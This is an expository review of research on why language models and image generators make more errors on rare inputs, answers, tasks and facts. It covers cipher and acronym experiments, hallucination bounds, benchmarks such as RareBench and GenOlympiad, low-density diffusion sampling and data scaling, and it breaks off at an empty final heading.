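The model gives "changed" a probability of 0.0020/0.0029, or 69%, so it gets the word wrong. If the message had really contained "changed" and the error rates were the same, the model would have been right 99.98% of the time. Better decoding would also fix the error. If the mistaken likelihood were 0.0005 instead of 0.02, the model would give "chanted" a probability of 95%.

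The prior therefore matters only when the likelihood is noisy. McCoy and colleagues expect more noise on rare tasks, because the training data contains few examples of them. They expect the probability of the input to matter less, because neural networks usually handle new inputs well when they resemble the training data. The exception is a task like recalling a birthday, where that particular name must have appeared in the training data.

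### Ciphers, acronyms and counting

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3 on 11 tasks. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The probable sentences came from a news service. The researchers made less probable ones by having another model replace some words with unlikely but grammatical alternatives, then shuffled the words to make the least probable set. They used GPT-2, a separate, older model, to estimate the probabilities.

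| Task given to GPT-4 | What varied | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | Answer | 83% | 2% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin ("frogs" becomes "ogsfray") | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% |

Each condition in these tasks had 100 examples, so the standard error of the 38-point gap in the first row is about six points. In most tasks, the probability of the input had little or no effect; the exception, as predicted, was the birthday task.

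Shuffled sentences are ungrammatical as well as improbable, so a cleaner test replaced one word of an ordinary sentence with an unlikely word that still fitted the grammar. In the earlier example, GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Both GPT models produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

Task rarity had an even stronger effect. In C4, a large collection of web text, the most common cipher shifts are 1, 3 and 13, and rot-13 is over 100 times as common as rot-12. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with those three shifts and fewer than 3% with any other. Rot-13 has another advantage, because moving 13 places forwards or backwards gives the same letter, so a model that shifts in the wrong direction still gets the right answer. But that cannot explain the scores for shifts of 1 and 3. Small shifts aren't simply easier either, since GPT-4 failed with a shift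 of 2.

When models failed on a rare shift, they often produced a well-known quotation. GPT-4 decoded a rot-10 message about a doctor of humanities as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The Bayesian account predicts this kind of mistake. If the model cannot tell which sentences fit the cipher, all the likelihoods are about equal, so the prior determines the output.

The acronym experiment kept the answer the same and changed only the task. Joining the first letters of "revolve edifice scrappy panicky outlast negated drizzle" gives RESPOND. Joining the second letters of "prequel leaping ascetic splurge policed invader edifice" also gives RESPOND, but people rarely form acronyms that way. Each condition used 1,000 lists of seven words, and all five models did much better on first letters. The probability of the answer word also affected most models, but the effect was not statistically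 significant for Claude 3.

Counting is harder to interpret, because large numbers are both rarer in text and harder to count to. GPT-4's accuracy rose at multiples of ten, which are common in text but no easier to count to than their neighbours. Its accuracy also correlated more strongly with how often a number occurs (0.84 in absolute value) than with its size (0.70).

Several checks support the conclusion that probability itself affects accuracy. A spelling test confirmed that the models could identify the letters in their tokens. Logistic regressions, which estimate how each factor changes the odds of a correct answer, controlled for length and the other probabilities. GPT-4 scored higher on the ciphers when asked to work step by step, but it still did better with probable answers and common shifts.

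McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the tasks, though people also read probable sentences more easily and do better on tasks they have practised. The experiments therefore show that these models are sensitive to probability, but not how much more sensitive they are than people.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version, o1-preview. The model got 100% of the first-letter acronyms right and 99.9% of the second-letter ones. On the original versions of all five pairs of tasks, it did about equally well on the common and rare variants.

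o1 was still more accurate when the answer was more probable. When it decoded ciphers, its accuracy was 92% for the most probable sentences and 47% for the least probable. It also did worse on rare tasks than on common ones when the tasks were hard enough. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the words into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order. It decoded rot-12, the rarer cipher, as well as rot-13 when the message was a probable sentence, but less well when it was not.

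o1 used far more tokens to reason through the second-letter acronyms than the first-letter ones, even though its accuracy was almost the same. Its token use showed no such difference on the original versions of sorting and two other tasks.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, behaved similarly in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025). It decoded a cipher correctly but repeatedly flagged its answer as possibly wrong because the text "does not make sense in English". In a further test with a shift of 3, it failed all five attempts, although it could get the intermediate steps right.

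*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) measured models' priors more directly, by giving three small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asking which of 26 shifts had produced each one. A random string carries no evidence for any shift, so a consistent preference must come from the model. All three models clearly preferred some shifts over others, and each model had different preferences. This confirms one part of the Bayesian account, that models favour some answers before seeing any evidence. The experiment does not measure how many errors these preferences cause on real messages.

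Ciphers and acronyms are rare versions of familiar tasks. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) instead uses tasks that probably don't appear in models' training data. It draws simple artificial languages at random from a set of 78,786. Each language is a rule that accepts some strings built from three letters and rejects others. For example, a rule might accept only strings with an even number of a's.

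In one task, the model saw 30 strings that the rule accepts and had to complete another. In the other, it saw a string with a mark after each letter showing whether the rule accepts the string up to that point, and had to supply the last mark. For comparison, a simple program called a 6-gram looked for earlier places with the same last five symbols and copied what came next.

| | Completing a string | Supplying the last mark |
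|---|---|---|
| Search through every possible rule | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| 6-gram program | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| o3-mini | 81.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5, with the best explanation of the structure | 87.5% | 96.7% |

GPT-5 did worse than the simple program until the prompt explained what kind of rule to look for. With that explanation, it did as well as an exhaustive search on the second task. Its main difficulty there was working out the task from examples rather than carrying it out. The explanation helped less with completing strings. GPT-5 was tested on only 30 languages, so each of its scores is uncertain by several points.

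The newest model in these comparisons is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the comparisons do not show how sensitive the strongest models of late 2026 are. The problem also affects a model much less if it can write and run a program, because a program that shifts letters works equally well for every shift and every sentence.

### Rare facts

Reasoning can't reveal a rare fact such as an obscure person's birthday, so the model must have learned it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data.

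For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The researchers found such documents by using software to identify the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of text. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large model of the time, rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000.

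The counts are rough, since in a sample of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. But counting documents that mention both names worked better than counting those that mention only one. Single-name counts no longer correlated with accuracy among questions whose two names rarely appeared together.

Questions about rare facts might also be harder in general. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues looked at people's answers to a second set of questions and found that people did best on those with the fewest relevant documents. These people had the relevant text in front of them, so the result rules out the idea that the questions are harder to understand, but it doesn't show how well people remember rare facts.

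A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence that the documents themselves matter. Kandpal and colleagues chose questions with different numbers of relevant documents, deleted all those documents from the training data and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. On questions that originally had many relevant documents, this model did much worse than one trained on the full data. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few.

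Extrapolating from the models of 2022, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to do well on the rare questions without looking anything up. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the best ones had stored nearly all of them. Their errors came mostly from failing to recall what they had stored. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and the gains were largest for rare facts and for questions asked in reverse. The facts all came from Wikipedia, so the result may not extend to facts that only one obscure web page mentions.

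### A lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that some errors about rare facts are unavoidable for a certain kind of model. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. The proof uses the singleton rate, s, which is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once.

The singleton rate estimates how often new questions will come up. If the training examples arrived in random order, the last one would be new only if its question appeared nowhere else in the data. So if 20% of examples have a question that appears only once, about 20% of future questions will be ones the model has never seen. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing. The bound concerns errors on these unseen questions, not on the once-seen facts, which a model may well have memorised.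 In Feldman's theory, by contrast, the once-seen examples are the ones a model needs to memorise.

With at least 99% probability, a model trained on N examples has

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, E is 364. The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model is. It compares how much probability the model and the true distribution give to the answers that the model considers more likely than 1 in E.

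Suppose 20% of the training examples about birthdays are singletons and the model is perfectly calibrated, so that δ is zero.

| Training examples, N | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Below zero, so no restriction |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

A companion result shows that the bound is nearly tight. With 100 million examples, a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1%.

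A calibrated model must make these errors because it has to give specific birthdays about as often as they appear in the training data, and it can only guess when it has never seen the person's name. A model that answered "I don't know" about every unseen person would make no errors. The bound allows this because the model's δ would be about 20%.

The proof also assumes that the answers follow no pattern, that each fact can be written in only one way, that the training data contain no mistakes, and that the questions in use have the same mix as those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher when several of these assumptions fail. But the bound applies to base models, before developers train them further to be helpful and truthful. That training can make a model less calibrated, in which case the bound no longer implies that it must make errors.

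*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which presents an earlier version of the theory, found no statistical reason for such errors on arithmetic or on facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books. Invented references therefore need another explanation. In the simulations reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), the error rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its errors, as the theory would suggest.

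*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that anyone who can count facts in the training data can estimate how often a well-calibrated model will make such errors.

### Equally hard problems with unequal scores

Accuracy can also vary widely on problems that seem ordinary. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave models a short puzzle in which Alice has some brothers and some sisters. It asks, "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is one more than the number of sisters Alice has, because Alice is also her brother's sister.

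The researchers used four versions of the problem, which differed in the numbers and in whether brothers or sisters came first. GPT-4 was right nearly every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. Its average over the four versions was 48%, which hides this difference. The researchers ran each combination of version and prompt wording at least 30 times, so chance cannot explain the gap.

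Control questions narrow down the cause. One kept the numbers of brothers and sisters but changed the question to "How many girls are there in total?" The calculation is identical, yet the large differences between versions disappeared. Two other controls, about Alice's siblings and her sister's brothers, gave similar results. The models could evidently read the numbers, interpret the family relationships and add one, but they did not reliably include Alice in the group the question was about.

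Reasoning models did better on average, but their results also varied between versions. The team rewrote the puzzle to be about male and female friends, to reduce the chance that the models had seen it before. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for school students.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Puzzle about friends |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning | 72.6% | 0.3% |
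| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |

Two other OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, varied much less and averaged above 70% on three related puzzles. They may have seen similar puzzles in training, because the original had been public since May 2024.

That concern is realistic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, solved nearly all versions of the original puzzle but did badly on a closely related puzzle that was not yet public. The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original puzzle. It went from solving almost none of the original puzzles to solving most of them, but still failed on the related one.

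These results show that models can be unreliable on easy problems, but not that improbability is the reason. Nezhurina and colleagues did not report how probable each version was, and there is no obvious reason why four sisters and one brother would be rarer in text than the reverse. With so few versions, it is also hard to separate the effects of the numbers from those of word order. Running one version 60 times gives a precise score for that version but provides little evidence about how models would perform on others.

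### Rare words in grammatical sentences

Text can also become much less probable while a model's judgement hardly changes. BLiMP tests English grammar with pairs of sentences, such as "Irene hired that man" and "Irene hired those man". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher likelihood. *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation* (White and Arase, 2026) introduces FreqBLiMP, a version that replaces the original words with words of a chosen frequency. In the rarer versions, the pair might become "Irene revitalized that procurator" and "Irene revitalized those procurator".

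| Frequency of the new words | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 79.7% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| 4,000 to 100,000 per billion words | 72.5% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| 160 to 1,000 per billion | 71.7% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| 16 to 100 per billion | 70.8% | 71.9% | 74.9% |

Most of the drop came from replacing the words at all, even with fairly common ones. Llama-3.1-8B dropped 7.2 percentage points with the common replacements and another 1.7 with the rarest. White and Arase point out that any replacement can make a sentence less natural. For example, "revitalise procurators" is a less likely phrase than "hire men". If the test had compared only the original sentences with the rarest versions, the whole 8.9-point drop would have seemed to come from rare words.

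Sentence likelihood fell steeply as the words became rarer, but the gap in log-likelihood between the good and the bad sentence stayed about the same. The correlation between word frequency and this gap was below 0.015 in absolute value for every model. A detector based on perplexity would therefore flag many sentences whose grammar the model judges as well as that of sentences with more common words.

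The effect varied with the kind of grammar. Accuracy on matching words like "that" and "those" to their nouns fell by 3.6 points between the common and the rarest replacements. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points on sentences like "He is tough to work with", where the alternative was "He is likely to work with".

### When improbability causes the error

The cipher and grammar results are compatible because the tests involve different comparisons. Both sentences in a FreqBLiMP pair contain the same rare words, so if "procurator" makes each sentence 1,000 times less probable, the ratio between their probabilities does not change. When a model decodes a cipher, it chooses between a rare word and a common one, so the rare word's lower probability makes the model less likely to choose it. White and Arase tested only sentence pairs with the same rare words, so their models might still replace "procurator"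 with a more common word when writing a sentence.

Improbability is therefore most likely to cause an error when a more familiar answer competes with the correct one and the model is uncertain what the input requires. With facts, rarity has its effect earlier, during training, because the model has little chance to learn the answer. Other errors on rare inputs are caused by factors that tend to accompany rarity rather than by rarity itself.

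Tokenisation can also affect results on rare text, because models often split rare words into more tokens than common ones, which lowers a sentence's likelihood and hides the spelling. White and Arase found the same pattern when they measured likelihood per character, so longer token sequences do not explain their result. Kalai and colleagues give an example where tokens probably do matter. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The word is not rare in text about the model, but the model may receive it as pieces such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out letter by letter and gets the right answer, 1.

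However, changing the tokens can create new problems. Accuracy fell when Gupta and colleagues put commas between letters so that every model would split the strings the same way.

A task can also be ambiguous. Pig Latin has several variants that differ only in what they add to words that begin with a vowel, so "and" can become "anday", "andway" or "andyay". If the prompt does not say which variant to use, a model that chooses the most common one has not made a mistake. McCoy and colleagues therefore included an example in the prompt to show which variant they wanted. Even then, most models did better at writing the more common variants. The puzzle about friends was also ambiguous without an extra sentence saying that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends.

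### Controls for a test of rarity

A sound test has to make the input, answer or task rarer while keeping other sources of difficulty the same. The experiments above suggest several controls:

- Use the same correct answers for the common and the rare task, as in the acronym experiment.
- Include a version that replaces common words with other common words. This shows how much of a drop comes from the replacement itself.
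- Check the difficulty independently, with people or a simple program, under the same conditions as the model.
- Record the number of tokens in each item, and test whether the model can spell the words if the task depends on letters.
- Explain the task fully in one condition and give only examples in another, to separate failing to identify a task from failing to carry it out.
- Write many different items instead of running a few of them many times, and keep some unpublished.
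- Estimate rarity from counts in a large body of text or from a model that is not being tested.
- Record "I don't know" separately from wrong answers, because a model may abstain more often on rare questions.

The items should also be hard enough that the model makes some mistakes. On the original acronym task, o1 would have seemed unaffected by rarity if the researchers had looked only at its accuracy.

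The Bayesian account can be tested further by varying the task and the answer together. If rare tasks make the likelihood noisier, the prior should have more influence on them, so an improbable answer should do more harm. Suppose a model decodes messages with these results:

| | Probable sentence | Improbable sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Common shift | 98% | 96% |
| Rare shift | 90% | 60% |

An improbable sentence lowers the score by two points with the common shift and by 30 with the rare one. Scores near 100% can't differ much, so comparing logits is safer. In logits, the fall is 0.7 with the common shift and 1.8 with the rare one. The two falls would be equal if rarity made every message harder by a fixed amount, so the two kinds of rarity still reinforce each other. The results for o1 roughly fit the predicted pattern, since it did equally well on rot-12 and rot-13 when the sentence was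 probable and worse on rot-12 when it was improbable.

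## Testing image generators on rare requests

For an image generator, a rare input is a description of something that few training pictures show, such as a furry frog or a mouse chasing a cat. The words in the description can all be common. A typical error is to draw the usual thing instead, for example a cat chasing a mouse.

### Why images drift to the common version

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes a little at each step. The network estimates how to change the noisy picture to make it more probable given the prompt, and this estimate is poor when there are few training examples. *Rare-to-Frequent* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified model that describes a picture with just two coordinates, one for an attribute such as "furry" and one for the kind of animal. Real pictures of furry frogs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in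 each coordinate. The distribution the network learns has the right centre but a standard deviation of 20 along the attribute coordinate.

The pull towards the centre of a bell curve is the distance from the centre divided by the variance. For a picture five units from "furry", the pull should be 5, but the network produces a pull of 5/400, or 0.0125. The prompt then hardly affects whether the frog ends up furry.

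Furry dogs share the attribute, and the training data contains many of them. In the example, their centre lies ten units away along the animal coordinate. If the model follows a mixture of 80% frog direction and 20% dog direction, the spread along the attribute falls from 20 to about 2.2, while the centre moves only two units towards dogs. The overall distance from the true distribution falls from 19 to about 2.3.

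The wide bell curve is an assumption, and it explains why rare pictures are unreliable but not why they turn into common ones. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, suggest that a common opposite takes over. Their test, RoleBench, covers ten actions in both directions, such as "cat chasing mouse" and "mouse chasing cat". A vision-language model scored how well each caption fitted the images. These are the results for DALL-E 3:

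| Prompt | Fit to common caption | Fit to reversed caption |
|---|---|---|
| Common direction | 88.3% | 60.6% |
| Reversed direction | 84.9% | 68.9% |

Even when the prompt asked for the reversed scene, the images fitted the common caption better. The other four generators showed the same pattern. A scoring model that favoured common captions could produce a similar table, so these scores alone do not prove that the images were wrong. However, the generators could draw a mouse chasing a boy, which is probably also rare but has no common opposite. Language models made a similar error with ciphers when a familiar word competed with the right one.

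Guidance, the setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely, adds to the problem. At each step, the generator predicts the noise with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with the prompt − w × prediction without it

A larger w usually gives clearer but less varied images. The loss of variety is easiest to see in an older form of guidance. It multiplies the probability of each picture by a classifier's confidence in the requested class, raised to a power s. Suppose 90% of a model's pictures of a class are typical and get a confidence of 0.9, while 10% are unusual and get 0.3. The unusual share falls to 3.6% when s is 1 and to 0.14% when s is 4.

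### RareBench and Rare-to-Frequent

Park and colleagues built RareBench, a set of 320 prompts of eight types. Five types describe a single object, such as "a hairy frog", "a banana-shaped apple" or "a yawning crab", and three combine several objects. For most types, GPT-4o proposed objects that almost never occur with a given attribute, and people chose among the proposals. People supplied the most complex prompts themselves.

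GPT-4 judged that 98.1% of the prompts contained a rare concept, compared with 17.4% in T2I-CompBench, an older test. These figures are based on GPT-4's judgement rather than a count of training examples. In a separate experiment, the team measured rarity by how often each animal appeared in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. When they asked Stable Diffusion 3.0 for flower-patterned animals, the results got worse as the animal became rarer in that collection.

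Their method, Rare-to-Frequent (R2F), applies the idea of mixing directions without retraining the generator. For "a hairy frog", GPT-4o generates a more common phrase with the same attribute, "a hairy animal". The generator alternates between the two prompts in the early steps and then continues with the original alone. GPT-4o's output also determines when the alternation stops, which can be after 10% of the steps for an overall shape and after 80% for fine detail such as hair. If the generator keeps using the common phrase until the end, the image tends to show what that phrase describes instead of the rare subject.

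GPT-4o and ten people rated how well each image matched its prompt on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. The human raters saw the images from all methods side by side, without the methods' names.

| Type of prompt | Stable Diffusion 3.0: GPT-4o | Stable Diffusion 3.0: people | With R2F: GPT-4o | With R2F: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual property | 49.4 | 66.9 | 89.4 | 86.3 |
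| Unusual texture | 53.1 | 62.7 | 81.9 | 71.5 |
| Relation between objects | 51.2 | 55.2 | 58.8 | 57.9 |
| Mean of all eight types | 61.5 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 73.7 |

R2F raised the mean rating by 14.2 points when GPT-4o rated the images but by only 6.7 when people did. GPT-4o had also helped write the prompts and plan the images, so the human ratings are better evidence. The scores are averages, so 73.7 does not mean that 73.7% of the images were correct.

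When GPT-4o paraphrased the prompts to make them easier to draw, Stable Diffusion's score for unusual actions rose from 71.9 to 85.6, above R2F's 80.0, but its score for unusual shapes fell from 76.3 to 65.6.

R2F did not solve the problem of reversed roles. When Malakouti and Kovashka applied it to SDXL, an older generator, the images still fitted the common caption better, by 15.7 points. Their fit to the requested caption fell from 56.6% to 43.4%.

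All the RareBench images came from one random seed, which fixes the starting noise. *Generating Images of Rare Concepts Using Pre-trained Diffusion Models* reports that generators can draw rare concepts correctly if the starting noise is carefully chosen, so one image per prompt can understate what a model can do. A generator that succeeds 30% of the time would produce at least one correct image in ten attempts 97% of the time. R2F's images also depend on the phrase GPT-4o suggests, which is not always the same, and *ADAPT* (2026) reports that the images vary significantly as a result.

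Researchers still use RareBench, but not always with its original scoring. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses two automatic measures of how well the image matches the text, along with ratings from a language model and a user study. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with the original ones.

### Image models of 2026

Newer generators have largely solved some older tests. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the best scores on GenEval, which checks for simple objects, colours and counts, rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. OpenRouter's *Media benchmarks* still includes another well-known test, a wine glass filled to the brim, because almost every wine photograph shows a glass about a third full. Success on one famous prompt proves little, since developers can train for it.

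*GenOlympiad* contains 801 prompts chosen to be hard for current models. One of its nine categories covers scenes that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating because it got the lowest score. Its strict score is the share of tasks in which the image meets every hard requirement, and its relaxed score gives partial credit.

| Generator | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
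| GPT-Image-1 | 7.0 | 15.2 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 10.1 | 19.9 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 14.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 23.0 | 36.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 48.7 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 27.8 | 39.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 38.4 | 50.2 |

The GPT-Image series has clearly improved, and having a language model rewrite the prompt helped about as much as moving to the latest version. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote programs to draw the pictures, had a larger lead over Nano Banana Pro across all nine categories (40.5 to 23.9) than on unusual scenes, so its advantage is not specific to those scenes. Exact quantities also remain hard. Nano Banana Pro had a strict score of 17.1 in the category that includes precise angles and instrument readings.

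The grading is more careful than asking a vision-language model whether the image is right. To check a count, for example, the system draws a box around each object, asks whether the boxes are correct, and has a program count them. On 117 questions that needed such evidence, this method agreed with people 91.5% of the time, compared with 68.4% for asking the model directly. The extra care matters for rare scenes because vision-language models tend to give the answer that fits a typical scene.

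When the system cannot locate the objects, it leaves the task out of the score. This happened more often with weaker generators, so the models are scored on somewhat different sets of tasks. *GenOlympiad* also has no ordinary versions of its prompts, so its low scores cannot be attributed to rarity alone.

Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, using 1,092 scenarios with three versions each. The first version follows the laws of nature or society, the second changes a law and describes the visible result, and the third changes the law but does not describe the result, so the generator has to infer it. Every generator, including GPT-Image-1.5, scored lower on the changed versions, though Nano Banana Pro's scores fell comparatively little. With Qwen3-VL as the judge, SANA 1.5, a smaller model, scored 0.82, 0.35 and 0.23 on the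 three versions.

The scoring rule exaggerates the drop somewhat, because a generator that scores below 0.5 on the ordinary version of a scenario gets zero on both changed versions. But another experiment supports the idea that familiar names lead generators to produce the usual picture. When Lei and colleagues replaced the names of common objects and attributes with descriptions, scores rose on the version that states the result.

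### Sampling from sparse regions

A generator can also neglect unusual examples of an ordinary category. Sehwag and colleagues, whose measures of rarity use distances between image features, developed a way to steer a diffusion model towards such examples. Their sampler works as follows:

1. Choose a class and start from random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model propose a slightly cleaner picture.
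3. Shift the proposal so that its features fit the chosen class less well, relative to the other classes.
4. Shift it again so that a second network, trained to tell real photographs from generated ones, rates it as more realistic.
5. Add a little fresh noise and repeat, for 250 steps in all.

Without the shift towards realism, strong steering produces poor images, because a bad picture, like an unusual one, fits the class badly. The alternative is to generate images normally and keep only the unusual ones, which is slow. Collecting 5,000 images in one very unusual range this way would take about 17 days on one processor, compared with under three days for the guided sampler.

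Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, do without the extra network. At each step, their sampler estimates what the finished picture will look like. It then uses one classifier in two opposite ways, pushing the noisy picture away from the class and pulling the estimated finished picture towards it. The sampler aims for a distribution proportional to

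p(noisy picture | class) × p(class | noisy picture)^(−a) × p(class | estimated finished picture)^b

Raising a gives more unusual images, and raising b makes them more realistic, up to a point.

The table compares the samplers on ImageNet images 64 pixels wide. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better.

| Sampler | FID | Recall |
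|---|---|---|
| No added guidance | 2.08 | 0.63 |
| Standard guidance | 5.48 | 0.53 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 5.70 | 0.68 |
| Singh and colleagues, more varied setting | 4.23 | 0.67 |
| Singh and colleagues, more realistic setting | 3.04 | 0.65 |

Standard guidance reduced recall by ten points, while both low-density samplers raised it above the unguided level. The newer sampler had slightly lower recall than the older one but a better FID.

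Sehwag and colleagues checked more thoroughly that the images were valid and new. To test validity, they measured precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and found that the shift towards realism raised it. Their search for copied training photographs, described earlier, found none. The photographs nearest to the generated images sometimes belonged to another class, but the researchers judged that the generated images still showed the right one. This judgement matters because precision does not measure whether an image shows the right class. Some images were unusual only in their zoom, viewpoint or background.

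Singh and colleagues relied on FID, recall and, at a higher resolution, visual examples from three classes. None of these would reveal copying. A generator that reproduced a random selection of its training photographs would do very well on both FID and recall.

### What the usual metrics miss

FID compares only the means and covariances of image features, so a small group of images hardly affects it. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 is of a rare kind whose features lie ten units from the rest along one direction, in which the other photographs have a variance of 1. A generator that never produced this kind but matched everything else perfectly would have an FID of about 0.0025. The smallest difference in FID between any two samplers in the table is about 0.2.

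Recall measures coverage more directly, but it is still an average. Missing that kind entirely would lower recall by at most 0.001, far less than the differences between the samplers above. Precision and recall are also least strict where examples are sparse. They usually count an image as covered if it lies inside a sphere around an image from the other set, where the sphere's radius is the distance from its central image to a near neighbour in the same set. Where images are far apart, the spheres are large, so a distorted picture can count as realistic, and a rare photograph can count as covered by a generated image that only vaguely resembles it.

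None of the three metrics uses the prompt. A flawless picture of a cat chasing a mouse gets full credit for realism even if the user requested a mouse chasing a cat. The metrics also need real photographs for comparison, and there may be none of a banana-shaped apple.

Automatic measures of how well an image matches its prompt can be wrong. Park and colleagues found that a measure based on BLIP, an image-and-text model, scored a correct picture of a big hippopotamus and a small mouse at 0.03 out of 1. It scored a picture that failed to show the requested triangular bookshelf at 0.95.

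## Reducing errors on rare inputs

More training data is usually the first remedy for errors on rare inputs, because it needs no new method. If that costs too much, a team can give rare groups more weight in training or add synthetic examples of them. Once deployed, a model can also avoid some errors by looking things up or declining to answer.

### More data

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied how a model's performance on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in the training data. They took 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish", "abbey" and "brushing teeth", from 27 test collections and counted the pictures of each in five large sets of captioned pictures. A picture counted only if its caption named the concept and an image-tagging model also detected it. They compared these counts with the results of 10 CLIP models and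 24 image generators.

CLIP's accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the count, so each tenfold increase in frequency came with a gain of about the same number of points. The generators' scores followed a similar trend.

Suppose each tenfold increase in training pictures of a concept adds 10 percentage points to a model's accuracy, and the model recognises the concept 40% of the time after training on 400 pictures. Its accuracy would be 50% with 4,000 pictures and 70% with 400,000, so gaining 30 points would take a thousand times as many pictures. If the original 400 came from a collection of 400 million, the whole collection would have to grow to 400 billion to supply them at the same rate. A team that searched for that concept specifically would need to gather fewer than 400,000 more, but it can only search for concepts that someone has thought to name.

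Adding another large sample of the web is unlikely to fix the shortage of rare concepts. Concept frequencies in four of the training sets had pairwise correlations of 0.63 to 0.97, so a concept that is rare in one set tends to be rare in all of them. Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the difference was smaller for larger models.

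The trend is across different concepts, so it doesn't prove that adding examples of one concept would raise accuracy on it at the same rate. A wormsnake, for example, may be hard to recognise partly because it looks like other snakes. The trend is not just due to common concepts having more near-copies of the test pictures in the training data. Removing the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures lowered accuracy but left the same trend.

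*Nothing from Something* (2026) added different numbers of problems involving zero to a small language model's training data. With 64 of these problems, the model solved over 60% of new ones, and with 1,024 it solved over 90%. A model can therefore learn a single narrow concept from far fewer examples than the log-linear trend suggests.

Combinations of concepts are harder to cover than single concepts, because the 4,029 concepts above form about 8 million pairs, too many to collect one by one. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how much more often two concepts occurred together in CLIP's training data than chance would predict. CLIP's accuracy on synthetic pictures of such pairs closely followed this measure, with a gap of 18 points, and larger models helped only a little.

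### More varied data

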